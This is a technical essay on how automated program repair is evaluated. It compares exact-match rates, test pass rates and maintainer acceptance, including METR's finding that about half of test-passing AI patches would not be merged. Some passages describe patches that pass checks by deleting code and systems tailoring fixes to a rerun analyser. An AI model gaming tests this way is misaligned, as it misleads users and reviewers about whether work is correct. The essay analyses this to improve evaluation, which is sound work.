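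| Free choices (n) | Match probability if q = 0.90 | Match probability if q = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 95% |
| 5 | 59% | 77% |
| 10 | 35% | 60% |
| 20 | 12% | 36% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 8% |

A model that makes the same choice as the developer nine times out of ten would match only about one fix in eight if each fix involves 20 choices, even though every patch could be correct. Ideally, a functional check accepts any of the options, so free choices alone don't lower the pass rate.

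qⁿ probably exaggerates how much the match probability falls as fixes get longer, because it assumes that choices are independent, and real choices are not. A model that has learned a project's naming style will tend to get several names right together, and a model that takes a different approach from the developer's will miss on almost everything. In the extreme case, where matching one choice guarantees matching all the others, the match probability stays at q however long the fix is.

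The results on "Patches in the Wild" fit this. Tufano and colleagues report a single-attempt rate of 9.2% for short methods and 3.2% for longer ones. If the longer methods involved twice as many free choices, squaring the short-method rate would predict less than 1%. For DeepDebug, the same calculation predicts 3.5% from a short-method rate of 18.7%, and the actual rate was 11.4%. The actual rates may be higher than predicted partly because the choices depend on each other. Another reason is that a fix leaves most of a method unchanged, so a method twice as long doesn't necessarily need a fix with twice as many choices. Tufano and colleagues suggest that the decline itself has a different cause, since a longer method has more places where the fault could be.

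Very short fixes produce the highest scores. Mashhadi and Hemmati (2021), in *Applying CodeBERT for Automated Program Repair of Java Simple Bugs*, reproduced the developers' code in 19% to 72% of cases, depending on the dataset version. Cai and Jiang used bugs from the same source, which are typically in a single statement, and their best models matched 57.3% of the reference fixes. One of those models reached 14.1% on Defects4J, which contains more varied Java bugs.

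### Where exact match is still in use

Exact match can't pick a patch for a new bug, because a new bug has no reference fix, so scores that allow many attempts are easy to overrate. The model of Tufano and colleagues wrote 50 patches for each method, and for half of the short methods, one of the 50 matched the reference fix. But a developer with a new bug would receive 50 patches and no indication of which was right. Tufano and colleagues acknowledge that someone would still have to run tests on the candidates.

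One benefit of this limitation is that a repair system can't tailor its patches to a reference fix it has never seen, whereas it can tailor them to an analyser it reruns.

Recent papers mostly use exact match when tests are missing or alongside another metric. Cai and Jiang studied how to train models on a few hundred to about a thousand examples, using six datasets in four programming languages. They say most of these datasets have no tests. They made exact match their main metric after trying a "naive copy", which returns the faulty code unchanged. Because a fix usually changes little of the code, the naive copy scored between 57 and 91 out of 100 on CodeBLEU, a measure of similarity to the reference fix, but its exact-match rate was zero.

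Meta's 2025 evaluation of patches for code reviewers' comments used both exact match and a functional check. In 2026, Li and colleagues evaluated fixes for compilation errors using exact match, compilation and manual analysis. When models had to write a patch without exploring the project, GPT-5 got the code to compile for 146 of the 200 errors, and manual analysis judged 82 of its patches correct. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, 116 compiled and 73 were judged correct. But Gemini matched the developer's fix 48 times and GPT-5 only 40, so ranking the models by exact match alone would have put Gemini first.

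## True quality: what it means for a fix to be right

Berabi and colleagues present the pass rate and the exact-match rate as bounds on "some 'true' metric" but don't define that metric. Presumably they mean the share of issues for which a system writes a good fix. But people mean different things by a good fix, and a patch can be good in one sense and bad in another.

### Equivalence, correctness and acceptance

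A strict definition is equivalence: the patched program behaves exactly like the program with the reference fix, whatever the input. If p(x) is what the patched program does on input x, and C′(x) is what the program does after the reference fix, then the patch is equivalent to the reference fix if

```
p(x) = C′(x)   for every input x
```

Unlike exact match, equivalence ignores how the code looks.

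Correctness compares the patch with what the developers intended, and they may be happy with several behaviours. Let S(x) be the set of results they would accept on input x. A patch is a correct fix if

```
p(x) ∈ S(x)   for every input x
```

"Every input" includes inputs unrelated to the flagged issue, so a patch that removes a vulnerability but breaks the search page is not a correct fix. Any patch equivalent to a correct reference fix is also correct, but a correct fix need not be equivalent to the reference fix, because S(x) may contain more than one result.

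Acceptance means that a maintainer, a developer who decides what goes into a project, would merge the patch. Maintainers want code that works, but they also care about its style, how hard it will be to maintain, and whether the patch changes more than it should. So they may accept one patch and send back another that behaves identically.

### Two secure fixes that behave differently

In the file server example, patch (b) applies `path.basename` like the reference fix but stores the cleaned name in a new variable. Patch (c) computes the full path and rejects any path outside `www`. The table shows where an upload ends up, assuming the server already has a `www/photos` folder.

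| Name the user supplies | Before any fix | Reference fix and (b) | Patch (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| `cat.png` | `www/cat.png` | `www/cat.png` | `www/cat.png` |
| `photos/cat.png` | `www/photos/cat.png` | `www/cat.png` | `www/photos/cat.png` |
| `../server.js` | `server.js`, outside `www` | `www/server.js` | nowhere, because the function throws an error |

Patch (b) is equivalent to the reference fix and patch (c) is not, although both are secure.

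Whether (c) is correct depends on what the developers wanted, which the code doesn't settle. If they wanted every upload directly in `www`, (c) is too permissive. If their users sort pictures into subfolders, (c) is correct and the reference fix breaks a feature, because `home/cat.png` and `holiday/cat.png` would both become `www/cat.png` and the later upload would overwrite the earlier one. If the developers don't mind either way, all three patches are correct. There is some evidence that subfolders mattered, since the original program kept them, and some that they didn't, since the developer chose `path.basename`.

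A maintainer would probably merge (b) without much thought. Patch (c) is longer and throws an error that the function calling `uploadFile` doesn't catch, so a maintainer might ask for error handling first. Another maintainer might prefer (c) because a refused upload is easier to notice than one the server silently renames.

Even judging equivalence requires deciding what counts as behaviour. For `cat.png`, the variable `dest` holds a relative path after the reference fix and an absolute path after (c), but the file ends up in the same place. Most people would ignore this difference unless another part of the program reads `dest`.

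### Why no program can compute these

Le, Bao and colleagues (2018), in *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment*, point out that comparing a generated patch with the developer's is a variant of the program equivalence problem. That problem is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can give the right answer for every pair of programs. To see why, take any program Q that has no visible output and consider two functions:

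```
function f() { return 0; }
function g() { runQ(); return 0; }
```

The two programs behave the same if and only if Q eventually stops. An algorithm that decided equivalence for all programs could therefore decide whether any program stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

This doesn't make every comparison hard. Anyone who reads patch (b) can see that it does the same as the reference fix. Showing that two patches differ is also often easy, since one input on which they behave differently, such as `photos/cat.png`, is enough. But two patches that agree on a thousand test inputs may still differ on the next one.

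Deciding correctness is at least as hard as deciding equivalence, because equivalence is the special case in which the developers would accept only the behaviour of the reference fix. S(x) is also rarely written down. Le and colleagues say that complete specifications are very hard to obtain in practice, and that repair systems typically use tests instead. A test suite specifies what should happen on a few inputs, and the reader has to judge the rest.

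Acceptance is easier to observe, because an evaluator can ask a maintainer. But the answer depends on which maintainer the evaluator asks, and an expert has to spend time on every patch.

### How researchers decide that a patch is correct

In practice, researchers read the patches. They call a patch plausible if it passes the tests, then compare it with the reference fix and label it correct if the two seem to mean the same. Liu, Bissyandé and colleagues (2020), in *On the Efficiency of Test Suite based Program Repair*, noticed that nobody had defined "the same". They went through patches that the creators of six repair tools had published with labels, and worked out which differences those researchers had been willing to overlook. Some patches were identical to the reference fix apart from whitespace, layout and comments. For the others, Liu and colleagues list ten example rules, including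 these:

| Difference the researchers accepted | Does behaviour change? |
|---|---|
| An `if` statement replaces a conditional expression | no |
| The patch copies in the code of a method instead of calling it | no, if the copy is complete |
| The patch leaves unneeded code in place | no, but the code is untidier |
| The exception has a different message | yes, in the message |
| The patch checks for more missing values | perhaps, depending on the surrounding code |

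Some of these judgements take more knowledge than they seem to. In one example of the first rule, the developer's code puts `null` into an array when an element is missing, while the generated patch skips that element. The results are the same only because Java fills a new array of objects with `null`.

So the label "correct" in this literature is slightly looser than equivalence, since it allows a patch to change an error message, which is a change in behaviour. It is also stricter than correctness as defined above. Patch (c) fits none of the ten rules, so a researcher who applied them literally would not label it correct, even if the developers would have been happy with it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their rules are incomplete, so they avoid calling the remaining patches incorrect. They add that the reference fix may itself be wrong.

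Using these rules, they compared 16 repair tools on Defects4J, a collection of Java bugs. ACS, which repairs conditions and ranks its candidate patches carefully, produced plausible patches for 22 bugs and correct ones for 17 of them. Nopol, which also repairs conditions, produced plausible patches for 31 bugs but a correct patch for only one of them.

Researchers still label patches in much the same way. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRACREPAIR*, first check whether a plausible patch matches the developer's fix. Exact match saves work because a matching patch needs no further reading. If the patch doesn't match, they judge by hand whether the two are equivalent, so the people who built the system decide whether those patches are correct. With GPT-4o, their system produced a plausible patch for 413 bugs and a correct one for 333.

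### How reliable the labels are

Le and colleagues tested such labels by asking outsiders to judge 189 patches from eight repair tools. They recruited 35 professional Java developers, with 3.5 years of experience on average, and five of them judged each patch. The developers saw the generated patch beside the reference fix, along with the source files and the failing tests. They were asked whether the two patches were semantically equivalent and could answer "yes", "no" or "I don't know".

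| Agreement among the five developers | Judged incorrect | Judged correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five gave the same definite answer | 95 | 23 | 118 (62.4%) |
| All who gave a definite answer agreed | 132 | 23 | 155 (82.0%) |
| A majority gave the same definite answer | 152 | 35 | 187 (98.9%) |

Raw agreement can look better than it is when most patches are bad. Two people who labelled patches at random, calling 80% of them incorrect, would agree 68% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

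```
κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
```

The agreement score is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Its average over pairs of developers was 0.691, which by a common convention counts as "substantial".

Le and colleagues then compared the majority's labels with those given by the researchers behind the repair tools. The two agreed on 166 of 187 patches (88.8%), but most of that agreement was on patches that were clearly bad. Of the 43 patches that the researchers had labelled correct, the majority of outside developers judged 10 incorrect. The researchers labelled only two patches incorrect that the majority thought correct, and in the other nine disagreements they had left the label as unknown. Published counts of correct fixes from these tools are therefore probably somewhat too high.

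*How Different Is It Between Machine-Generated and Developer-Provided Patches?* (2019) contains a similar warning. The study collected 185 patches that the creators of the repair tools had labelled correct. Another group had already rechecked 11 of them and found two wrong, so the researchers asked 27 undergraduates to check the rest.

Automatically generated tests missed most of the incorrect patches that people identified. Le and colleagues used two programs, DiffTGen and Randoop, to generate tests from the reference fix, and counted a patch as incorrect if it behaved differently from that fix on any test. Of the 152 patches that the majority judged incorrect, DiffTGen caught 27, Randoop caught 31, and together they caught 51, about a third. But neither program flagged a patch that the majority thought correct, and they caught one that its own researchers had labelled correct. Generated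 tests therefore seem more useful for checking human judgments than for replacing them.

Some of the developers may have disagreed because they understood the question differently. Le and colleagues asked 11 who had differed from the majority to look again, without telling them that they had differed. Eight replied, and five of them changed their minds, which suggests they had made a mistake. Of the other three, one was unsure about a complicated expression, one pointed to a small difference that others might ignore, and one thought the two patches had similar intentions. The last two probably applied different standards, one closer to equivalence and the other closer to correctness.

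None of the 35 developers had worked on the projects. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that their consensus is an outside reference and gives no direct access to the unwritten specification. Five outsiders might well agree that patch (c) differs from the reference fix without knowing whether users of the file server need subfolders.

### Would a maintainer merge the patch?

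Maintainers are more likely to know whether a fix is right, and METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has compared their decisions with test results, starting with a small trial. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large open-source projects, and 38% of its attempts passed the tests written by the projects' developers. METR's own staff then reviewed 15 of the patches and found none that a project could merge as it stood. Of the four reviewed patches that had passed the tests, one had a fault in its main function, all lacked adequate tests of their own, and three lacked proper documentation. The reviewers estimated that these four would take an average of 26 minutes each to fix.

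METR followed this in March 2026 with a larger study by Parker Whitfill, Cheryl Wu, Joel Becker and Nate Rush. They had four active maintainers review 296 AI-written patches for 95 issues in SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark that grades patches by running the developers' tests. Two of the maintainers were from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one was from Sphinx, a documentation generator, and one was from pytest, a testing tool. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025.

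For the main analysis, the maintainers reviewed only patches that had passed the benchmark's tests, and METR counted every failing patch as rejected. The maintainers worked on GitHub as usual and either accepted each patch or requested changes, giving the main reason. METR didn't tell them who or what had written a patch. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, because nobody had told the agents to write any.

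Maintainers can be inconsistent or strict, so METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate gets an adjusted score of 50%.

On average, the acceptance rate was 24.2 percentage points below the benchmark score with the adjustment and 34.9 points below without it. These figures imply that about 58% of patches passed the tests and that maintainers would have accepted about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. METR concludes that roughly half of the passing patches would not be merged, even after allowing for noise in the maintainers' decisions.

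The adjusted gap depends heavily on the human acceptance rate, which METR estimated from only 47 patches. A 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 54% to 80%, and METR's error bars leave this uncertainty out. The adjusted gap would be about 16 points if the human rate were 54% and about 29 points if it were 80%. The gap is unlikely to vanish, but its size is less certain than the reported figure of 24.2 points implies.

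The gap also varied by project. It was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest patches, so the high figure may reflect that person's standards as much as the project's.

### Broken function and poor code

METR's maintainers could reject a patch because it didn't properly resolve the issue, because it broke other code, or because the code was poor, such as being verbose or not following the project's conventions. A patch rejected for either of the first two reasons is incorrect and should have failed the tests, but one rejected for poor code may still be correct. The 24 points therefore don't measure the share of issues for which the tests passed a broken patch.

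Both kinds of rejection were common enough to matter. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR as attributing "a meaningful chunk" of rejections to basic functional errors. The mix changed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more functional errors among its passing patches. With Claude 4 Opus, many patches that would previously have failed the tests passed, and maintainers objected only to their code quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet mainly improved code quality, while GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than the Claude models.

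Code quality is partly a matter of taste. In LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026), Simon Ritter of the Java platform company Azul argues that good or bad style "comes down to the maintainer's opinion". The 68% figure partly supports him, since these maintainers rejected about a third of the patches their own projects had once merged.

Fussiness about final details can't explain the whole gap, however. The maintainers also estimated how close each patch was to being mergeable. When METR counted every patch rated above 80% as a success, about 85% of the human patches qualified, but the models' adjusted scores were still only about half their test-based scores.

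METR is careful about what it concludes from this. The agents had one attempt and no chance to revise, whereas human developers usually respond to a reviewer's comments and try again. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches, and expects that better prompting could remove many of the quality problems. It lists other limits too:

- The study covers part of one benchmark and one way of running the models as agents.
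- The maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks.
- The issues were old, and reviewers may have recognised human patches that their projects had already merged. This could have raised the human acceptance rate and so made the adjusted gap look larger.
- The newest model was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from September 2025. Later models may do better on both measures.

### Merge decisions outside experiments

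Merge decisions depend on things other than the patch, though real projects produce thousands of them and they are probably easier to collect than other measures of acceptance. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked developers how willing they would be to accept a change without further explanation once it had passed the automatic checks. For refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does, 146 respondents were less willing when an AI had written the change and 21 were more willing. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) found that some maintainers closed pull requests only because they looked AI-generated. Most of the pull requests in that study closed without any comment. METR avoided much of this problem by hiding who had written each patch, although some reviewers may have guessed.

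Maintainers can also be more lenient than an automatic check. In *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026), projects merged 73.5% of the pull requests, and many of those introduced new static analyser warnings. A functional check that allows no new alerts would reject them. A busy maintainer may merge a change that is wrong, so acceptance doesn't guarantee correctness.

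### How the definition changes the gap

Suppose a system writes one patch for each of 100 issues, that 80 pass the functional check, and that 20 of those match the reference fix. Of the other 60 passing patches, 15 behave exactly like the reference fix, 20 do something else that the developers would be happy with, and 25 are wrong. Suppose also that every matching patch is correct, that no correct fix fails the check, and that maintainers would merge three in five correct fixes and nothing else. The numbers are invented, but they show how much the definition matters:

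| What counts as a good fix | Good fixes | Points below the pass rate | Points above the exact-match rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | 35 | 45 | 15 |
| Correctness | 55 | 25 | 35 |
| Acceptance | 33 | 47 | 13 |

The pass rate overstates this system's performance by 25 points for a team that only needs working code, and by 47 points for a project with strict maintainers.

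## The argument that the two metrics bound true quality

Berabi and colleagues call the pass rate an upper bound and the exact-match rate a lower bound in part of a single sentence, which is mainly about the trade-off between creative and canonical fixes. They don't argue for the bounds, but the reasoning is easy to reconstruct. It needs two premises:

- P1: Every patch that matches the reference fix is correct.
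- P2: Every correct fix passes the functional check.

Suppose that a system writes one patch for each issue, and call the share of issues with a correct fix the true rate. If P1 holds, the system has at least as many correct fixes as matching patches. If P2 holds, it has at least as many passing patches as correct fixes. Therefore

```
exact-match rate ≤ true rate ≤ pass rate
```

### The claim as nested sets

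Under the premises, every matching patch is a correct fix, and every correct fix passes the checks. The diagram shows where the four patches for the file server belong, assuming that the analyser is the only check, that it recognises the safeguard in patch (c), and that the developers are happy with how (c) treats subfolders.

```
+- all patches ---------------------------------+
|  +- patches that pass the check -----------+  |
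|  |  +- correct fixes -------------------+  |  |
|  |  |  +- exact matches -------------+  |  |  |
|  |  |  |  (a) reference fix          |  |  |  |
|  |  |  +-----------------------------+  |  |  |
|  |  |  (b) new variable, (c) path check |  |  |
|  |  +-----------------------------------+  |  |
|  |  (d) upload line deleted                |  |
|  +-----------------------------------------+  |
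+-----------------------------------------------+
```

If the analyser doesn't recognise the safeguard, (c) is a correct fix that doesn't pass, and this diagram has no region for such a patch.

P1 depends on the developers' reference fix being correct, and P2 depends on the check accepting every correct fix, including ones its designers never thought of. Apart from these conditions, both premises seem almost true by definition, since a copy of a good fix is a good fix, and a correct fix removes the issue and breaks nothing, which is all the check requires.

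Neither premise requires passing patches to be correct. A check that accepts everything gives an upper bound of 100%, which is valid but useless.

Berabi and colleagues mention that their analyser sometimes produces false positives. In static analysis, a false positive is usually an alert about harmless code, which could make the check reject a correct fix and so contradict P2. But their previous sentence is about passing a check by deleting all the code, so they may mean bad patches that pass. Such patches would loosen the upper bound without making it wrong.

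P1 also depends on what "correct" means. If a patch only has to be equivalent to the reference fix, P1 holds even when the reference fix is bad, because identical code behaves identically. If it has to be acceptable to maintainers, P1 looks doubtful. A system that exactly reproduced the human-written patches in METR's study would have an exact-match rate of 100% but, with the same reviewers, an acceptance rate of about 68%.

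A fix that does what the developers intended is probably closest to what Berabi and colleagues meant by a correct fix, since their labellers had to agree that each reference fix correctly fixed its alert.

### What the bounds require

The bounds can hold even if the premises are false. To see this, sort the patches into four groups:

| | Passes the check | Fails the check |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | correct and accepted | false rejection |
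| Wrong | false pass | wrong and refused |

The number of correct fixes equals the number of passing patches, minus the incorrect patches that pass (false passes), plus the correct patches that fail (false rejections). It also equals the number of matching patches, minus those that match a bad reference fix (wrong matches), plus the correct fixes that differ from the reference fix (correct non-matches).

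```
correct fixes = passing patches  − false passes  + false rejections
correct fixes = matching patches − wrong matches + correct non-matches
```

These equations hold however bad the check or the reference fixes are, because they only count patches. They also show exactly when each bound holds:

```
true rate ≤ pass rate          if and only if   false rejections ≤ false passes
exact-match rate ≤ true rate   if and only if   wrong matches ≤ correct non-matches
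```

P2 rules out all false rejections, but the upper bound requires only that they not outnumber the false passes. Likewise, P1 rules out all wrong matches, but the lower bound requires only that they not outnumber the correct fixes that differ from the reference.

### A worked example

Suppose that a system writes one patch for each of 200 issues. Of these, 120 pass the check and 30 match the reference fix. Someone who knows the truth finds that 24 of the passing patches are wrong, that the check has refused 6 correct fixes, and that 2 of the matches are wrong. The number of correct fixes is

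```
120 − 24 + 6 = 102
```

The true rate is 102/200, or 51%, which lies between the exact-match rate of 15% and the pass rate of 60%. The second equation must give the same total, so there are 74 correct fixes that don't match the reference fix (30 − 2 + 74 = 102). The lower bound holds by 36 percentage points and the upper bound by 9, even though both premises are false here.

Now keep the 120 passing patches but suppose that only 4 are wrong, and that the check has refused 20 correct fixes.

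| | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Passing patches | 120 | 120 |
| False passes | 24 | 4 |
| False rejections | 6 | 20 |
| Correct fixes | 102 | 136 |
| Pass rate | 60% | 60% |
| True rate | 51% | 68% |

The true rate is now 8 points above its supposed upper bound. The check is wrong about fewer patches in the second case, 24 instead of 30, but most of its errors are now rejections of correct patches.

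A better check can break the upper bound on the same set of patches. Suppose the check in the first case gains tests that catch 22 of the 24 false passes and reject no other patches. The number of passing patches falls from 120 to 98, so the pass rate is now 49%, while the true rate is still 51%. The pass rate was 9 points too high and is now 2 points too low. It is a much better estimate, but it is no longer an upper bound, because the bound depended partly on the check accepting wrong patches.

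The lower bound is less likely to fail, because most systems write many correct fixes that look different from the developer's. It would fail if, say, 12 of the 30 matches were wrong and only 5 of the other 170 patches were correct, since that would leave 23 correct fixes, fewer than the number of matches. A model that had memorised a benchmark with many bad reference fixes might produce this result.

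These errors cancel only in the totals. In the first case the bounds hold, but a product that hides failing patches would still withhold six good fixes from its users and show them 24 bad ones.

### What published counts leave out

Researchers often publish a number of plausible patches and a smaller number of correct ones. They look for correct patches only among the patches that passed the tests, so the second number can't exceed the first, and these counts don't confirm the upper bound. Liu and colleagues write the relation as C ⊆ P, where C is the set of correct patches and P is the set of plausible ones, and say that it always holds.

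Recent work continues this practice. *SiblingRepair* (2026) divided 1,751 plausible patches among three of its researchers, who compared each patch with the developer's fix. The assigned reader could decide on 1,529 of them alone, and all three discussed the other 222. This review is careful, but it can't reveal a correct fix that failed the tests. In terms of the first equation, it measures passing patches minus false passes and leaves out false rejections.

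Reading the rejected patches to find correct fixes would take far too long. The 16 repair tools that Liu and colleagues compared made 347,603 attempts on 395 bugs, and only about 640 passed the tests. That leaves nearly 347,000 patches to read, almost all of them presumably bad.

The published counts show how many correct patches the tests would have to reject for the pass rate to fall below the true rate. ACS, the most precise of the 16 tools, produced plausible patches for 22 bugs and correct ones for 17, so for 5 bugs its only passing patches were incorrect. If the tests rejected correct patches from ACS for at least 6 of the other 373 bugs, its true rate was higher than its pass rate.

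*BRIEF* (2026), which adds what it calls a repair-intent interface to existing repair systems, reports much larger counts. With GPT-6-Luna as the model, one of these systems, RepairAgent, produced plausible repairs for 336 of 835 bugs and correct repairs for 256. The bound would fail only if the tests had rejected correct repairs for at least 81 of the remaining 499 bugs, or 16%, compared with 1.6% for ACS. About three-quarters of the plausible patches were correct in both cases, but ACS passed the tests for so few bugs that it had hardly any false passes to offset missed fixes.

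These thresholds depend on the labels being right. If the researchers excluded correct fixes that behave differently from the developer's, there were fewer false passes than were counted, and fewer missed fixes would be enough to break the bound.

### Reading the interval

In the worked example, the interval from the exact-match rate (15%) to the pass rate (60%) exists because an evaluator who has only the two scores doesn't know which of the non-matching patches that passed are correct. This is different from a confidence interval. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in about 95% of repeated samples, and it narrows as the sample grows. Testing the same system on 20,000 issues instead of 200 would leave the interval between the two scores about as wide.

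Both bounds have sampling error. With 200 issues, the 95% confidence interval is about 53% to 67% for the pass rate and about 10% to 20% for the exact-match rate. To account for sampling error as well as the gap between the two metrics, an evaluator should quote a range of about 10% to 67%.

The midpoint isn't a best guess either. *RepairLLaMA* (2023) fine-tuned a small language model to repair Java functions and generated ten patches for each bug. Two of the researchers independently read every passing patch that didn't match the reference fix, and a third settled disagreements. The table counts a bug if any of its ten patches qualifies.

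| Benchmark | Bugs | Exact match | Judged correct | Passed the tests | Distance from lower to upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defects4J | 488 | 124 | 144 | 195 | 28% |
| HumanEval-Java | 162 | 75 | 109 | 118 | 79% |
| GitBug-Java | 90 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 50% |

The last column shows how far the judged number lies along the interval from the exact-match count to the pass count. On Defects4J, which contains bugs from real projects, the judged number is near the bottom of the interval. On HumanEval-Java, which contains artificial bugs inserted into short programming exercises, it is near the top, probably because short exercises are easier to test thoroughly, so fewer wrong patches pass. On GitBug-Java it is exactly at the midpoint, but nobody could have known that without reading the patches.

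However, the judged numbers don't necessarily equal true quality. The researchers counted matching patches as correct without reading them and didn't read patches that failed the tests, so the judged numbers had to fall inside the interval.

### Comparing two systems

Two systems are hard to rank when their intervals overlap. For the bounds to show that system A is better than system B, A's exact-match rate must be higher than B's pass rate. This is rare because pass rates are usually much higher than exact-match rates.

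*RepairBench* (Silva and Monperrus, 2024) tested leading models on 574 Java bugs. It reports the probability that a model's first patch passes all the tests and the probability that the patch has the same syntax tree as the reference fix. A syntax tree represents the structure of the code, so differences in layout don't count. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed the tests for 39.1% of bugs and matched the reference fix for 11.7%. Gemini 1.5 Pro passed for 28.2% and matched for 12.5%, the highest match rate of the models tested.

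If both premises hold, Claude's true rate could be anywhere from 16.5 points lower than Gemini's to 26.6 points higher. The bounds don't rank any two of the seven models with complete results. The highest match rate is 12.5% and the lowest pass rate is 23.0%, so all seven intervals overlap.

Silva and Monperrus rank the models by pass rate because it reflects what the code does when it runs. This is sensible, but treating the result as a ranking of true rates also assumes that the models' passing patches are about equally likely to be correct, and that the tests don't reject one model's correct fixes much more often than another's. The first assumption failed badly for the older tools that Liu and colleagues tested. Nopol passed the tests for more bugs than ACS but correctly fixed far fewer.

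When two systems' intervals overlap, one may still be better, and someone has to look at the patches to find out. *RepairLLaMA* compares two versions of its model that received the faulty code in different formats. On Defects4J, one passed the tests for 198 bugs and exactly matched the reference fix for 121, while the other passed for 195 and matched for 124. Manual labelling put the version with more matches ahead, 144 correct fixes to 139, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

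### Several patches for each issue

With k patches per issue, the natural true rate is the share of issues with at least one correct patch. The argument still works, because if P1 holds, an issue with a matching patch has a correct one, and if P2 holds, an issue with a correct patch has a passing one.

All three rates can only rise or stay the same as a system gets more attempts, but they needn't rise together. For security alerts that depend on the flow of data, Berabi and colleagues' fine-tuned Mixtral model has these rates:

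| Attempts (k) | ExactMatch@k | Pass@k | Width of the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.3% | 41.9% | 32.7 points |
| 3 | 17.9% | 73.0% | 55.1 points |
| 5 | 20.3% | 81.6% | 61.4 points |

Extra attempts give the model more chances to write a correct fix, but also more chances to pass the check with a wrong one. If a model can't solve an issue, and each of its wrong patches has a 10% chance of passing, independently of the others, then the probability that at least one of five passes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

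Extra attempts also make false rejections less likely to break the upper bound, because an issue now counts as a false rejection only if the check rejects every correct patch and accepts no wrong one. If the check rejects a correct patch 10% of the time, again independently, it rejects two in a row only 1% of the time. The rejections may not be independent, though. An analyser that doesn't recognise a path check will reject five versions of patch (c) just as it rejects one.

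The true rate with five attempts can also be higher than the share of issues for which a user gets a good patch. Suppose a product generates five patches for the file server and shows the user the first one that passes the analyser. The first patch passes because it deletes the line that writes the file, and the fourth is the reference fix. The issue counts towards ExactMatch@5, but the user gets the patch that breaks uploads. ExactMatch@5 is therefore not a lower bound on how often such a product shows a correct fix, even if P1 and P2 are true. Pass@5 remains an upper bound, since the product can't show a correct fix unless some patch passes.

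### An exact-match rate above the pass rate

P1 and P2 together imply that every matching patch passes the check. An evaluator can test this implication without knowing which patches are correct. One result in Berabi and colleagues' paper seems to contradict it.

Their main table of results contains 130 pairs of pass rates and exact-match rates. The pass rate is higher in 129 of them. The exception is StarCoder-7B-LongContext, a baseline they fine-tuned to read the 50 lines on either side of an alert instead of a shortened version of the file. With one attempt at security alerts that depend on data flow, it has a pass rate of 5.19% and an exact-match rate of 7.14%. If the two rates were bounds, the true rate would have to be at least 7.14% and at most 5.19%.

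The exact-match rate is 1.95 percentage points higher than the pass rate. If both rates are averages over the same issues, at least one matching patch must have failed the check, because if every matching patch had passed, the pass rate would be at least as high as the exact-match rate. This is true even if some issues have more weight than others, as long as both averages use the same weights.

If a matching patch that failed the check is correct, the check rejected a correct fix and P2 is false. If the patch is wrong, P1 is false. So at least one premise is false in these results, provided that the two rates cover the same issues.

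If each issue counted equally, the gap would be about ten of the 502 test issues in this category. But the percentages don't fit a simple count out of 502, since 26 issues would be 5.18% and 36 would be 7.17%. Berabi and colleagues may have averaged over issue types first, as the original TFix evaluation did, or they may have left some issues out.

They don't comment on the reversal, so any explanation is conjecture. Several seem possible:

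- The two rates may cover different issues. The formula for the pass rate averages over combinations of code, line and issue type, while the one for the exact-match rate also includes the reference fix. An issue with two reference fixes could count once in the first average and twice in the second. No matching patch need have failed in that case.
- Some reference fixes may raise new alerts. When Berabi and colleagues built the dataset, they required each fix to parse and to remove the old alert, but they don't mention requiring that it add no new ones. The pass rate does require this, so an exact copy of such a fix would fail.
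- Inserting a line moves the code below it down. If a file has two alerts of the same type close together, the analyser might find the other one where the old one used to be and conclude that the fix had failed.
- The model's output covers only part of the file, so the system has to paste it back, and a mistake there could break the code. But Berabi and colleagues say that they compute both rates on full files, and a damaged file shouldn't match the reference fix either.
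- One of the numbers may be a misprint.

Running the analyser on the reference fixes would quickly test the idea about new alerts. SWE-bench avoids the problem by grading patches only with tests that the developers' fix has passed.

With three attempts, the same model's pass rate is 8.93% and its exact-match rate is 7.57%, which is the usual order. Some of its matching patches may still have failed. The pass rate is higher whenever more issues have a passing patch but no match than have a match but no passing patch, so any of the other 129 pairs could also include matching patches that failed. The reversal is visible for this model because it had so few other passing patches. Mixtral's single-attempt pass rate on the same category is nearly 33 points above its exact-match rate, so ten such failures would be impossible to detect from the two rates.

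## Fixes that pass the check but are wrong

The pass rate can exceed the true rate of correct fixes only if the check accepts wrong patches. Researchers estimate how many wrong patches it accepts by applying stricter tests to patches that passed, or by reading those patches.

Studies report wrong fixes that pass the check either as a share of all passing patches or as the number of percentage points they add to the pass rate, and the two figures are easy to confuse. Suppose a system passes the check on 60% of issues, 25% of its passing patches are wrong, and the check rejects no correct fixes. The true success rate is then 45%, so the pass rate is 15 percentage points too high, not 25.

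### Systems that repaired bugs by deleting code

GenProg, an early repair system, was reported to have fixed 55 of 105 bugs. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined GenProg's patches and those of two similar systems, RSRepair and AE. They also built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality. It deletes lines, forces a condition to be always true or always false, or makes a function return early.

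| System | Bugs reported as fixed | Bugs with a patch that gives the right output on the tests | Bugs with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 of 105 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 of 24 | 10 | 2 |
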